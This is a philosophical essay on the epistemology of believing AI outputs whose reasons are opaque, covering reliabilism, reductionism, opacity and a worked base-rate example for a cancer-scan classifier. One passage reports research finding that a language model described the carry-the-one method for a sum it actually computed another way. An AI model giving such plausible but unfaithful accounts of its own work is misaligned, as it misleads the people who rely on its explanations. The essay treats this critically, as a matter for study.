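# Trusting Testimony from an AI System That Cannot Show Its Reasons

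## What it means for a source to be unable to show its reasons

In philosophy, testimony is a statement that a speaker offers as true and that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts every case in which one person tells another something, whether or not it happens in court. Much of what people believe rests on testimony, including their own birth dates. Philosophers have long asked when such a belief is justified, or roughly, when it is held on good enough grounds.

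AI systems now produce statements that look like human testimony. Some of these systems are language models, which write text in reply to a question, and others are classifiers, which sort an image or a record into a category. People believe the output on matters they cannot check, even though the system often cannot retrace how it reached its answer and any explanation it adds may not describe what produced that answer. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this output "testimony". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a testifier could in principle be a reliable robot. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions of the human kind. Whichever word one prefers, the hearer is in much the same position, because she has a statement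 without the evidence behind it.

### Believing an expert without the expert's evidence

That position is old and is called epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone else for a belief when one lacks the supporting evidence and often could not assess it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this can be rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, such as knowing that A has carried out the long inquiry the question demands. Hardwig holds that B can then rationally believe p, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot judge A's evidence and might not understand it.

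He argues for this mainly from the consequences of denying it. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could learn. If a belief were rational only when the person holding it had the evidence for it, most beliefs would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more.

But Hardwig denies that B's reason is evidence for p, since the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence. He adds that a chain of people who each cite the next establishes nothing unless it ends with someone who has the evidence. He concedes that others would use the word "evidence" broadly enough to include B's reason, and thinks most of his argument still holds if they do, so long as they grant that B's reasons depend on A's.

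A patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally need to know what doctors know to find out whether she is right. She can ask other physicians, but then she depends on them as well. Hardwig thinks she should not read up on her condition and make her own diagnosis. She can still object to the expert himself, on the grounds that he has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for his peers. Hardwig observes that such charges matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments for themselves.

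Marchal and colleagues extend Hardwig's starting point to AI agents: nobody can master every subject, so people will depend on these systems as they depend on scientists and journalists. But Hardwig's chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence. In an ordinary diagnosis, that person is the physician who looked at the scan. With a classifier, engineers can show that the program has mostly been right, which is evidence about the program, not about the patient. So either the system itself counts as having the evidence, or the argument needs another premise. Marchal and colleagues suggest one when they side with the view that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding anything, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. Hardwig's paper does not support that premise.

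### Opacity

Writers on AI often call such systems opaque. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Which elements are relevant depends on the process and partly on the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds trivial. Humphreys also calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to human beings, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

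Under the weaker definition, nearly every expert is opaque to nearly every layperson. The reasoning behind a cardiologist's diagnosis, for example, is opaque to the patient, though the patient might be able to follow it after ten years of medical training.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, read the relevant elements in the definition as the steps of a justification, and distinguish two ways of failing to know them. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them too quickly. Or she may have every step but be unable to survey them, meaning she can't check them all in the time she has. Someone who understands a processor's circuits and writes a tiny program to print a greeting can justify each step of its execution, so it is not opaque to her. She could not do this for a much longer program, simply because of its length. Humphreys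 quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who describes a related problem. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce so much tape that nobody could pick out the turbulence or the temperature.

Opacity therefore differs from secrecy. The engineers who build a language model can print out every number in it, but they did not choose those numbers. Training on large amounts of data set them, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the resulting strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman's objection that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that people can follow well-built, modular code. They reply that good engineering itself hides detail on purpose. Whoever is right about simulations, the objection hardly applies to a trained network, because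 no programmer wrote the strategies it learned.

The cardiologist also differs from these systems in that she can usually explain, at least partly, how she reached her diagnosis if a colleague asks. A source is opaque, in the sense that causes trouble with AI, when the people relying on it cannot follow how it reached its statement and it cannot retrace the steps for them.

### Three ways of failing

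A source may give no reasons, give reasons that did not produce its answer, or give its real reasons in a form no human can follow.

In the simplest case, a source can give no reasons at all, and this happens to people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* retells a story by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a dinner convinced that her polite and generous host is racist against Arabs. Thinking back over the evening, she cannot find anything he did that would justify the belief. If pressed, she would say that she "just knows". Her belief is true, and it came from subtle cues that the host gave off and she registered without being aware of it.

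Now imagine a hospital program that reads chest CT scans. It labels a nodule, a small spot in a patient's lung, as malignant and outputs nothing else. Before the hospital bought the program, its developers validated it by running it on many scans from patients whose diagnosis doctors had already established, and its labels were right in the great majority of cases. A doctor must now decide what to believe about this patient, given the label and the validation record. Something in the scan drove the label, just as something in the host's manner drove Nour's conviction, but the program cannot show what it was, and no one can tell her.

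Reasons that did not produce the answer are harder to spot, since nothing seems to be missing. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of his accent, then cites a gap in his employment history. The employer may sincerely believe that the gap was the reason. Showing that the gap was harmless will not change the decision, because the gap did not cause it.

Language models are prone to something similar because of how they work. A model handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. From all the text so far, it calculates a probability for every piece that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. If the user then asks "why?", the question is added to the text and the same process runs again. The earlier answer is part of the input, and some of the earlier calculations may feed into the new words,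 but the model keeps no log of how it arrived at its answer. Its reply is new text of a kind that training has made likely after such a question. A model's account of why it produced an answer is called a self-explanation. It is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer, and a plausible self-explanation may not be faithful.

Anthropic found one such failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now several generations old. Its researchers traced part of the model's computation as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The tracing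 method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and an example from one kind of sum shows that a model's explanation can differ from its computation but doesn't show how often this happens.

The example also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be a good argument. Carrying the one is a sound way to add, so a reader who follows the steps can confirm that the answer is 95 without relying on the model. But she has learned nothing about how far to rely on it for the next sum, because that depends on the method it actually uses.

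Reasons can also be genuine and complete even though no one person can grasp them all. Hardwig gives a human example from particle physics, a short paper with 99 authors. William Bugg, one of them, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups in different regions then divided up the analysis, measuring some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were after. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced.

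Hardwig uses letters to represent the structure. One scientist knows that m, and another knows that n. A third knows that the first knows m, and that m implies o. A fourth, relying on the second and the third, combines n with o and concludes p. A fifth hears p from the fourth. If this is the only way to know p, then either people can know things "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows p, and Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers.

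In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts it at 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers over it and confirmed that every step was valid. The proof came without a paper in ordinary mathematical prose. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said such a paper would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. The real figure is 60,000, and he suspects that most of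 it is unnecessary.

In Durán and Formanek's terms, mathematicians have access to every step of the proof but cannot survey them. Nothing is hidden or unfaithful. The physicists could at least divide their experiment so that someone understood each part. Humphreys accepts that comparison between large teams and computers only up to a point, because he thinks the opacity has a different source in each. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share and understand a proof and, above all, gain insight from it. That is a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true, and someone relying on the result needs only for it to be true.

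### Trust and reliance

English speakers talk of trusting both friends and ladders. Baier distinguishes the two attitudes in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). To trust someone, in her sense, is to rely on their good will. One can rely on people without trusting them in this way, by counting on their habits, their fear or their wish for profit. After a poisoning scare, shoppers who no longer trust the strangers around them may still buy food because they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

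The difference between trusting someone and merely relying on them shows when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Later philosophers often treat betrayal alone as the mark of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's wording was milder, since she wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down".

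The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects objections to her appeal to good will. People seem to trust strangers without presuming that they have good will. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers don't distinguish trust from reliance, and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low.

On that last view, the doctor can trust the nodule program as she might trust a colleague, but on Baier's view she can only rely on it. If the label turns out to be wrong, she has been disappointed, but only people can have betrayed her, such as developers who doctored the validation figures. If believing a statement requires only reliance, the doctor needs to know how often the program is right. If it requires trust in the demanding sense, no success rate will be enough, because a success rate doesn't measure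 good will.

### Whether the believer must have the grounds in view

A second distinction concerns the believer rather than the source. Internalists about justification hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the believer, so two people who are alike in every internal respect are justified in believing the same things. Many internalists take "internal" to mean accessible to the believer by reflection. Externalists hold that facts she has no access to, such as whether her way of forming beliefs is reliable, can also affect whether her belief is justified.

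The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Nour with Norman, an earlier character whom the internalist Laurence BonJour invented in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to find the belief unjustified, because from Norman's perspective it is no better than a hunch. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief that her host is racist is justified and counts as knowledge, although Nour, like Norman, cannot produce her grounds. Some externalists use Nour's case to resist BonJour's. Others accept that Norman's belief is unjustified and respond that justification requires both internal and external conditions.

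Internalists and externalists can disagree about the doctors in the hospital example. Suppose one doctor uses the nodule program as described, and another uses a worthless imitation with a forged validation record that reads exactly the same. The doctors would notice no difference between their situations, so an internalist has to treat them alike. If the first is justified in believing the label, so is the second. An externalist can say that only the first is justified. A third doctor uses the good program but has never seen any record of its performance. She is in Norman's position, and an externalist who thinks reliability is sufficient will call her belief justified, while an internalist will not.

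Neither camp's position alone requires the doctor to know why the program assigned its label. An internalist may be satisfied if the doctor knows the program's validation record and can reason from it. Requiring the program's own reasons is a further demand that needs a separate argument.

### Whether the doctor may believe the label

Philosophers give four main answers to whether the doctor may believe that the nodule is malignant. The first is that a reliable record is enough, so she may believe it because the label comes from a process that mostly gets such cases right. Durán and Formanek defend this view for computer simulations. The second is that hearers need grounds of their own, so she may believe it only if she has positive reasons to think the program reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on somebody else's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological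 Problems of Testimony* calls this position reductionism. The third is that she cannot take a program's word for anything, and that some person must be ready to defend the claim or withdraw it, and to take the blame if it was careless. The fourth and most demanding is that she should not believe the label until she has an explanation of what in the scan led to it.

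## The view that a reliable record is enough

Hardwig's chain of testimony has to end with someone who has the evidence, and a program that reads scans may not count as having any. Reliabilists think the chain can instead end in a process that mostly gets things right. Alvin Goldman gave this view its standard form, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). As Durán and Formanek state it, a person's belief in p at time t is justified if it results from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

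Goldman reached this view by comparing examples. Most people think beliefs are unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, and justified when they come from clear eyesight, memory or careful reasoning. He proposed that the two groups differ in how often the processes lead to error. Memory and reasoning work on beliefs a person already has, so their results can be false if those beliefs are false. Goldman therefore required that they mostly yield truths when they start from truths, and that the starting beliefs be justified too. A belief also loses its justification if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. For example, a doctor's diagnosis is unjustified if she has an unread biopsy report on her desk that would have led her to abandon it.

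Reliabilism does not require a believer to state her grounds, or even to know that her belief is justified. A woman who sees a cup on the table can justifiably believe it is there without knowing how her brain processes what she sees. Reliabilists see no reason to demand more of a machine than of her eyes, and Billy Wheeler, among others, has applied this view to the testimony of robots.

### Beliefs without grounds in people

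Adults no longer have the evidence for much of what they know. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Goldman describes Sally, who once read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science pages of a good newspaper. She still believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it. Goldman thinks she is justified. If she had learned it from a tabloid and forgotten that, he would say she was not, although she would feel just as sure and have just as little to say in its defence. Sosa, in *Reliabilism and Intellectual Virtue*, quotes Goldman's name for the theory, "Historical Reliabilism", which reflects the idea that a belief's justification depends on its past.

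An internalist can answer that Sally still has a reason for her belief, since she seems to remember the fact and knows that her memory is generally good. But that answer makes both versions of Sally equally justified, even though one of them got her belief from a tabloid.

Sally once had evidence, but philosophers' favourite example of someone who never had any she could state is the chicken-sexer. Hatcheries employ people to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when the visible differences are tiny. As philosophers tell it, a skilled sexer is almost always right and has no idea how she does it. In fact, there is a visible cue that people can describe. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave novices a short instruction on which shapes to look for, and the novices then did about as well as professionals on a set of photographs. Still, the reliabilist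 needs only the point that a sexer who had learned by practice alone would have been no less accurate for being unable to describe the cue.

The nodule program is in much the same position as the chick sexer. One complication is that the sexer knows she is good at her job, because the chicks grow up and the hatchery finds out whether she was right. Her case therefore combines a reliable process with plenty of evidence that the process is reliable.

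### Treatments that nobody can explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London adds that theories of disease have often been incomplete or wrong, and that doctors who relied on them gave patients treatments that testing later showed to be useless or harmful. He concludes that for a diagnostic system, careful testing on a well-defined task matters more than an ability to explain its outputs.

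I find no good reply to this from anyone who thinks that doctors must always know why something works.

The comparison is also weaker because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas the validation study of the nodule program measured only whether its labels were right. An accurate program might not help patients live longer. London's examples are also all backed by evidence, so his defense of prescribing drugs that work for unknown reasons does not extend to untested drugs that happen to work.

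### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's principle to computers by taking the simulation as the process. Under their computational reliabilism, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not.

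Since nobody can survey the steps of the computation, Durán and Formanek look for signs of reliability outside it. They list four sources, starting with verification and validation. In verification, engineers check that a program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended. In validation, they compare its results with real measurements to see whether it is accurate enough under the conditions of intended use. To verify the nodule program, engineers would check that it reads scan files properly and that the installed version computes the same scores as the tested one. Its validation is the study on patients whose diagnosis doctors had already established.

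Durán and Formanek consider these methods stronger than expert opinion because they rest on mathematics. That advantage only partly applies to a trained network. Engineers can check a simulation's code against its equations, but nobody has an equation for malignancy to check the nodule program against, so its reliability has to be established mostly by validation.

Robustness analysis means building several models with different structures and checking whether their results agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy by Ajelli and colleagues. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed even mixing within each. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people infected was 5–10% larger in the second because of the even mixing.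 Researchers therefore had better grounds for believing the timing than the size. Developers could do something similar for the nodule program by training networks of several designs and comparing their labels for the same patient. Agreement would mean less if all the networks were trained on the same scans, since they might have learned the same mistake.

The history of successes and failures covers the techniques used to build a program as well as the program itself. If a type of network has worked well on other medical images, that counts somewhat in favour of a nodule program that uses it. Failures are informative too. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism to catch software faults.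 Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a long record in one field can still introduce errors in another.

The remaining source is expert knowledge, which comes from the people who choose a model's assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. Radiologists decide what counts as a nodule, and would be suspicious if the program suddenly labelled half of them malignant. Durán and Formanek think expertise is weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) also give it more weight in medicine. They note that reliability can vary between institutions, as it did for IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in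 Copenhagen.

Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source contributes to reliability. If the nodule program does well in validation but differently designed networks disagree with it, the doctor can't tell from their account how to weigh the validation results against the disagreement. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which defends a compatible account of reliability, argues that computational reliabilism puts too little emphasis on how its indicators confer reliability.

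### Changes for machine learning

A simulation usually starts from a written theory, but a trained classifier may not. Durán uses a notorious example to show why this matters. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how likely a classifier is to rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Durán reads this as about 95% accuracy, which is a different quantity, but the score is high either way. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level. They took this as a sign that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples.

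Durán holds that this network's output, however accurate, does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network's categories have no connection with what researchers know about the social, psychological and legal sides of crime. He therefore replaces the four sources with three types of "reliability indicator". The first, technical performance, includes validation, robustness and the history of the methods. The second, scientific practice, includes expert knowledge and the system's use of established concepts and theories. The third, the social construction of reliability, covers the debates, tests and replications through which a community accepts or rejects a system's results.

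For the nodule program, the technical indicators would include its accuracy on the test scans. The indicators of scientific practice would include whether "malignant" in the training data meant what pathologists mean by it, or only what one radiologist suspected. The social indicators would include trials by independent radiologists at their own hospitals and published arguments about the cancers the program missed. Durán thinks good technical and scientific indicators are necessary but not enough without the social ones.

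His main example of the social type is BenevolentAI, a system that combines biomedical data with the research literature. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, including the one that causes shingles. The team accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, research continued, and laboratory tests supported the original proposal. This is a good account of how scientists came to accept a drug, but by the end they had evidence about the drug itself and no longer had to trust the system. The doctor looking at the nodule label has no such evidence until somebody does a biopsy.

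The face classifier also shows how far Durán has moved from Goldman. A strict reliabilist could reject the classifier because a high score on one set of photographs doesn't establish a tendency to be right about faces in general. Durán could agree, since he defines reliability as a propensity and says a track record alone does not establish it. But by that reasoning, a network that did tend to be right would justify the belief. Durán rules this out when he says accuracy makes no difference, so he must require something besides a tendency towards truth.

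### Rare errors and the people who use the system

Humphreys, who supplied the definition of opacity, objects that reliabilists count errors without considering how bad they are. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) sets out the objection and replies to it. Suppose the nodule program has been right about 9,700 of 10,000 scans, and then labels an obvious cancer benign. Its success rate drops from 97% to 96.99%, so by frequency alone it is almost as reliable as before, but Humphreys thinks one sufficiently serious error can be reason to stop calling it reliable. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), Durán and Pozzi raise a similar case against their own view and leave open whether doctors would still be entitled to rely on the system. They also concede that people usually have only a few of the relevant indicators, and that these may have too much influence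 on the verdict.

Durán's reply is that the right response depends on what caused the error:

- **A random fault.** If a one-off glitch was to blame, users have had bad luck and can go on regarding the system as reliable. To find out, they run it again under similar conditions, and if the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.
- **Changed conditions.** When people began wearing surgical masks, face-recognition systems met faces they had not been designed for. Users should suspend their judgement of reliability until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the system.
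- **A wrong indicator.** If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the one in use, users must adopt it. This resembles Goldman's safeguard about other available processes.
- **A missing indicator.** NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had thought to check for this, and Durán relies on scrutiny by doctors and researchers to catch such cases.

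The rerun test would do little for the nodule program, because a trained classifier normally gives the same scan the same label. Nearly every missed cancer would be missed again and so count as a systematic error. The advice about changed conditions is more useful, if somebody notices the change. Durán also suspects that Humphreys expects more than any theory of justification can provide, and Durán has a point, because human radiologists miss cancers too.

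Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that how reliable a system must be depends on the moral stakes, so a success rate that is good enough for recognising doors may be too low for recognising cancer. Durán and Jongsma bring in the stakes when the doctor decides whether to act. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable system's result without being justified in acting on it. If an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, though both groups may believe the algorithm. Similarly, the doctor could believe that the nodule is malignant and still want a biopsy before anyone operates.

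Schmidt and Blatt's other main objection is that a computer's output is not yet a belief. Somebody has to read it and decide what to believe, and she can get this wrong even if the computer is right. They imagine a robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice takes this as beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations is more careful. The same computation can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. Similarly, a doctor who accepts the nodule program's labels only when they match her first impression could be wrong far more often than the program is.

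Goldman would have sympathized somewhat with this, because in 1979 he counted only processes inside the believer's head. Durán now says the process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't work out the consequences. The wider the process becomes, the harder it is to say which success rate belongs to it, which philosophers call the generality problem.

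### Being reliable and having evidence of it

On Goldman's principle, a belief based on a program's output is justified by the program's reliability. The validation record only lets people find out that the program is reliable. The principle therefore favours a doctor who trusts a reliable program without having seen its record over one who trusts a worthless program because of a convincing but forged record.

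Many people find the verdict on the first of these doctors hard to accept, much as they do with BonJour's clairvoyant. The chicken-sexer seems a better case for reliabilism, but she gets feedback on her work, and so do the doctors who prescribe lithium. A proper test of Goldman's principle would need a sexer who was already accurate but had never learned any of her results. It is much less obvious that this sexer should believe what she is inclined to say about a chick.

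Durán and Formanek also object that Goldman's principle, as it stands, cannot explain why scientists bother with verification or robustness analysis. They propose that a researcher can know something by relying on a reliable simulation, without first having to justify the method. But if she thinks that a particular verification procedure is reliable, she has to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons can depend on a long chain of other reliable processes. A simulation that uses random numbers, for example, is only as good as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

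Durán calls the view externalist even though it requires reasons, and puts the word in the subtitle of *Beyond transparency*. He means that the justification comes from outside the algorithm, from sources such as validation methods and scientific debate, whereas advocates of transparency look for it inside. Philosophers usually use "external" to mean outside the believer's access. A validation report that a doctor has read is external to the algorithm but accessible to her, so Durán's answer does not settle whether the view is externalist in the usual sense. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that it is a hybrid, which requires a process that is in fact reliable and also requires people to give reasons for thinking so.

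Whether the doctor who has never seen the record is justified depends on how justification is defined. By the 2018 definition, she is justified because her belief comes from a reliable program. By the definition in *Beyond transparency*, she is also justified as long as the developers built and maintained the program with the right indicators, even if she doesn't know that they did. But Durán writes in an unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, that we have justification "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators", and the doctor has not identified any. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also treats identifying the indicators as the key to justifying the belief. If it is enough for someone else to have identified them, the doctor may be justified, but she then depends on that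 person as well as on the program.

In the most defensible version of the view, whether the doctor's belief is justified may depend only on how reliable the process is, as Goldman says, but whether she can responsibly claim that it is justified, or recommend the program to a colleague, depends on her evidence. This keeps the view externalist, but it gives little guidance to a hospital choosing between the good program and the imitation, because the hospital can act only on the evidence it has. People also need evidence to correct themselves. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that knowledge requires reliability, but defends an internalist standard because people improve what they know by reflecting on its grounds. A doctor who knew nothing about how the program was tested could not tell that her patient was unlike anyone in the test. Even a doctor who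 does know relies on a report that other people wrote about scans she has never seen.

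## The view that the hearer needs grounds of their own

Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs reasons for thinking a source reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on somebody's word. They would therefore ask the doctor why she believes that report. The view goes back to David Hume. It is called reductionism because it treats testimony as nothing more than perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone made a statement, remembers how such statements have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true.

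Reductionists mainly worry about gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Jennifer Lackey's example of a woman who sees aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what appears to be English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to disbelieve the notebook, but believing it would be irrational because she doesn't know whether aliens keep honest diaries. Someone who knew nothing about language models would be in a similar position when reading a chatbot's answer for the first time.

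Philosophers disagree about how much the hearer must have checked. Global reductionists require her to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could gather such reasons without relying on testimony, since to check what Alice says I may need to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may need to ask Carly. Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony is too mixed to have one level of reliability, since people are better informed about their own taste in music, for example, than about politics. Local reductionists, including Fricker, therefore require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Their version suits AI better, since a nodule classifier and a chatbot have even less in common than two human speakers do.

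Critics reply that three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked their reliability, and that a traveller can learn the way to her hotel from a stranger she knows nothing about. Fricker exempts young children, but that exemption does not cover the doctor. If she has compared some of the program's labels with later biopsies, she has grounds of her own, although a few dozen cases would not reveal a rare kind of failure. Otherwise she needs reasons to trust the people who wrote the validation report, because the report is itself testimony.

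In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker says that if knowledge requires reliability, an assumption she later questions, a hearer needs a filter that would block every false statement the hearer might easily have met. In experiments, people are poor at spotting liars from their manner. Fricker answers that in everyday life people screen speakers using what they know about society, which the experiments do not test. Few people have comparable knowledge of chatbots. But the filter can be weaker where false statements are less common, and a hospital that buys only well-tested programs has done much of the filtering for its doctors.

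### Believing by default

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought nature disposes people to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and gives them some sense of when not to believe it. On his view, a hearer needs no more proof that testimony is reliable than that her eyesight is. Coady and Tyler Burge are among his modern followers. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) discusses Burge's Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

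The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out Burge's argument for the principle: speech and writing indicate thought with a definite content, such thought indicates a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth. The hearer does not have to go through this argument, or even be able to understand it. Burge calls her warrant an entitlement. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that it rests on a competence for accepting what people say, and that this competence is in fact reliable in normal conditions.

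In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge extended this default to computers. On his account, a mathematician can be entitled to accept the result of a computer proof much as she would be entitled to accept a colleague's word. At the time, Burge believed that such knowledge could be wholly a priori, or justified without any help from sense experience. By 2011 he had given up that view because a hearer has to perceive the words before she can accept them, but he kept the Acceptance Principle.

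The extension is plausible for programs like the ones that checked the proof of the four color theorem. People designed them to apply rules that never lead from truth to falsehood, so the output can be traced back to a rational source. It is less plausible for a language model. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on one's own understanding of the words and one to rely on the rationality of their source. A user can understand a chatbot's sentence as well as a person's. But training makes well-formed sentences likely whether or not they are true, so good grammar is much weaker evidence of a rational source than it used to be.

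Even if the default entitlement to believe testimony covers chatbots, it will not be enough to justify most users' trust. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver is entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Anyone who has heard that chatbots sometimes invent facts likewise has some reason for doubt, and she needs some evidence to answer it. A local reductionist would have required roughly the same of her from the start.

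### Norman and the chatbot user

The best-known argument for requiring such evidence is BonJour's case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. BonJour concludes that reliability is not enough for justification when it is, in Fricker's words, "wholly unrepresented within the agent's own epistemic perspective". Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments depend on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

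Few chatbot users are quite like Norman, who has no evidence either way. Most have some evidence for trusting the chatbot, such as useful answers, and some against, such as mistakes they have caught and warnings they have read. The nearest match is someone who reads an AI-written answer without knowing which system produced it or how that system has performed. Suppose she puts one question to each of two chatbots, only one of which is reliable, and she cannot tell which. A strict reliabilist has to say that she is justified in believing the reliable chatbot's answer but not the other's. Many philosophers find that hard to accept when the two speakers are human, and it is no easier to accept when they are chatbots.

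Unlike Norman, a user who knows a system's test results can give a reason for relying on the system. But she cannot tell from its success rate alone how likely a particular answer is to be true.

### What a label is worth

Suppose that 1% of nodules like this patient's are malignant. The program labels 95% of the malignant ones correctly, and it wrongly labels 5% of the benign ones malignant. Among 10,000 such patients, the results would be:

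| | Nodule is malignant | Nodule is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Program's label: malignant | 95 | 495 |
| Program's label: benign | 5 | 9,405 |

The program is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 patients. But of the 590 it labels malignant, only 95, or about 16%, have cancer. A doctor who believed every label would almost never be wrong about a "benign" one, but would be wrong about roughly five in six "malignant" ones.

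So the doctor in the example should not yet believe that the nodule is malignant, even if she has read the validation report and its figures are all correct. She also needs to know how common cancer is among patients like hers. This is awkward for reliabilists too, because she is using two processes at once, believing the program, which succeeds 95% of the time, and believing its positive labels, which succeeds 16% of the time. The label is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of cancer by 19, from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, and that may be ample reason for a biopsy.

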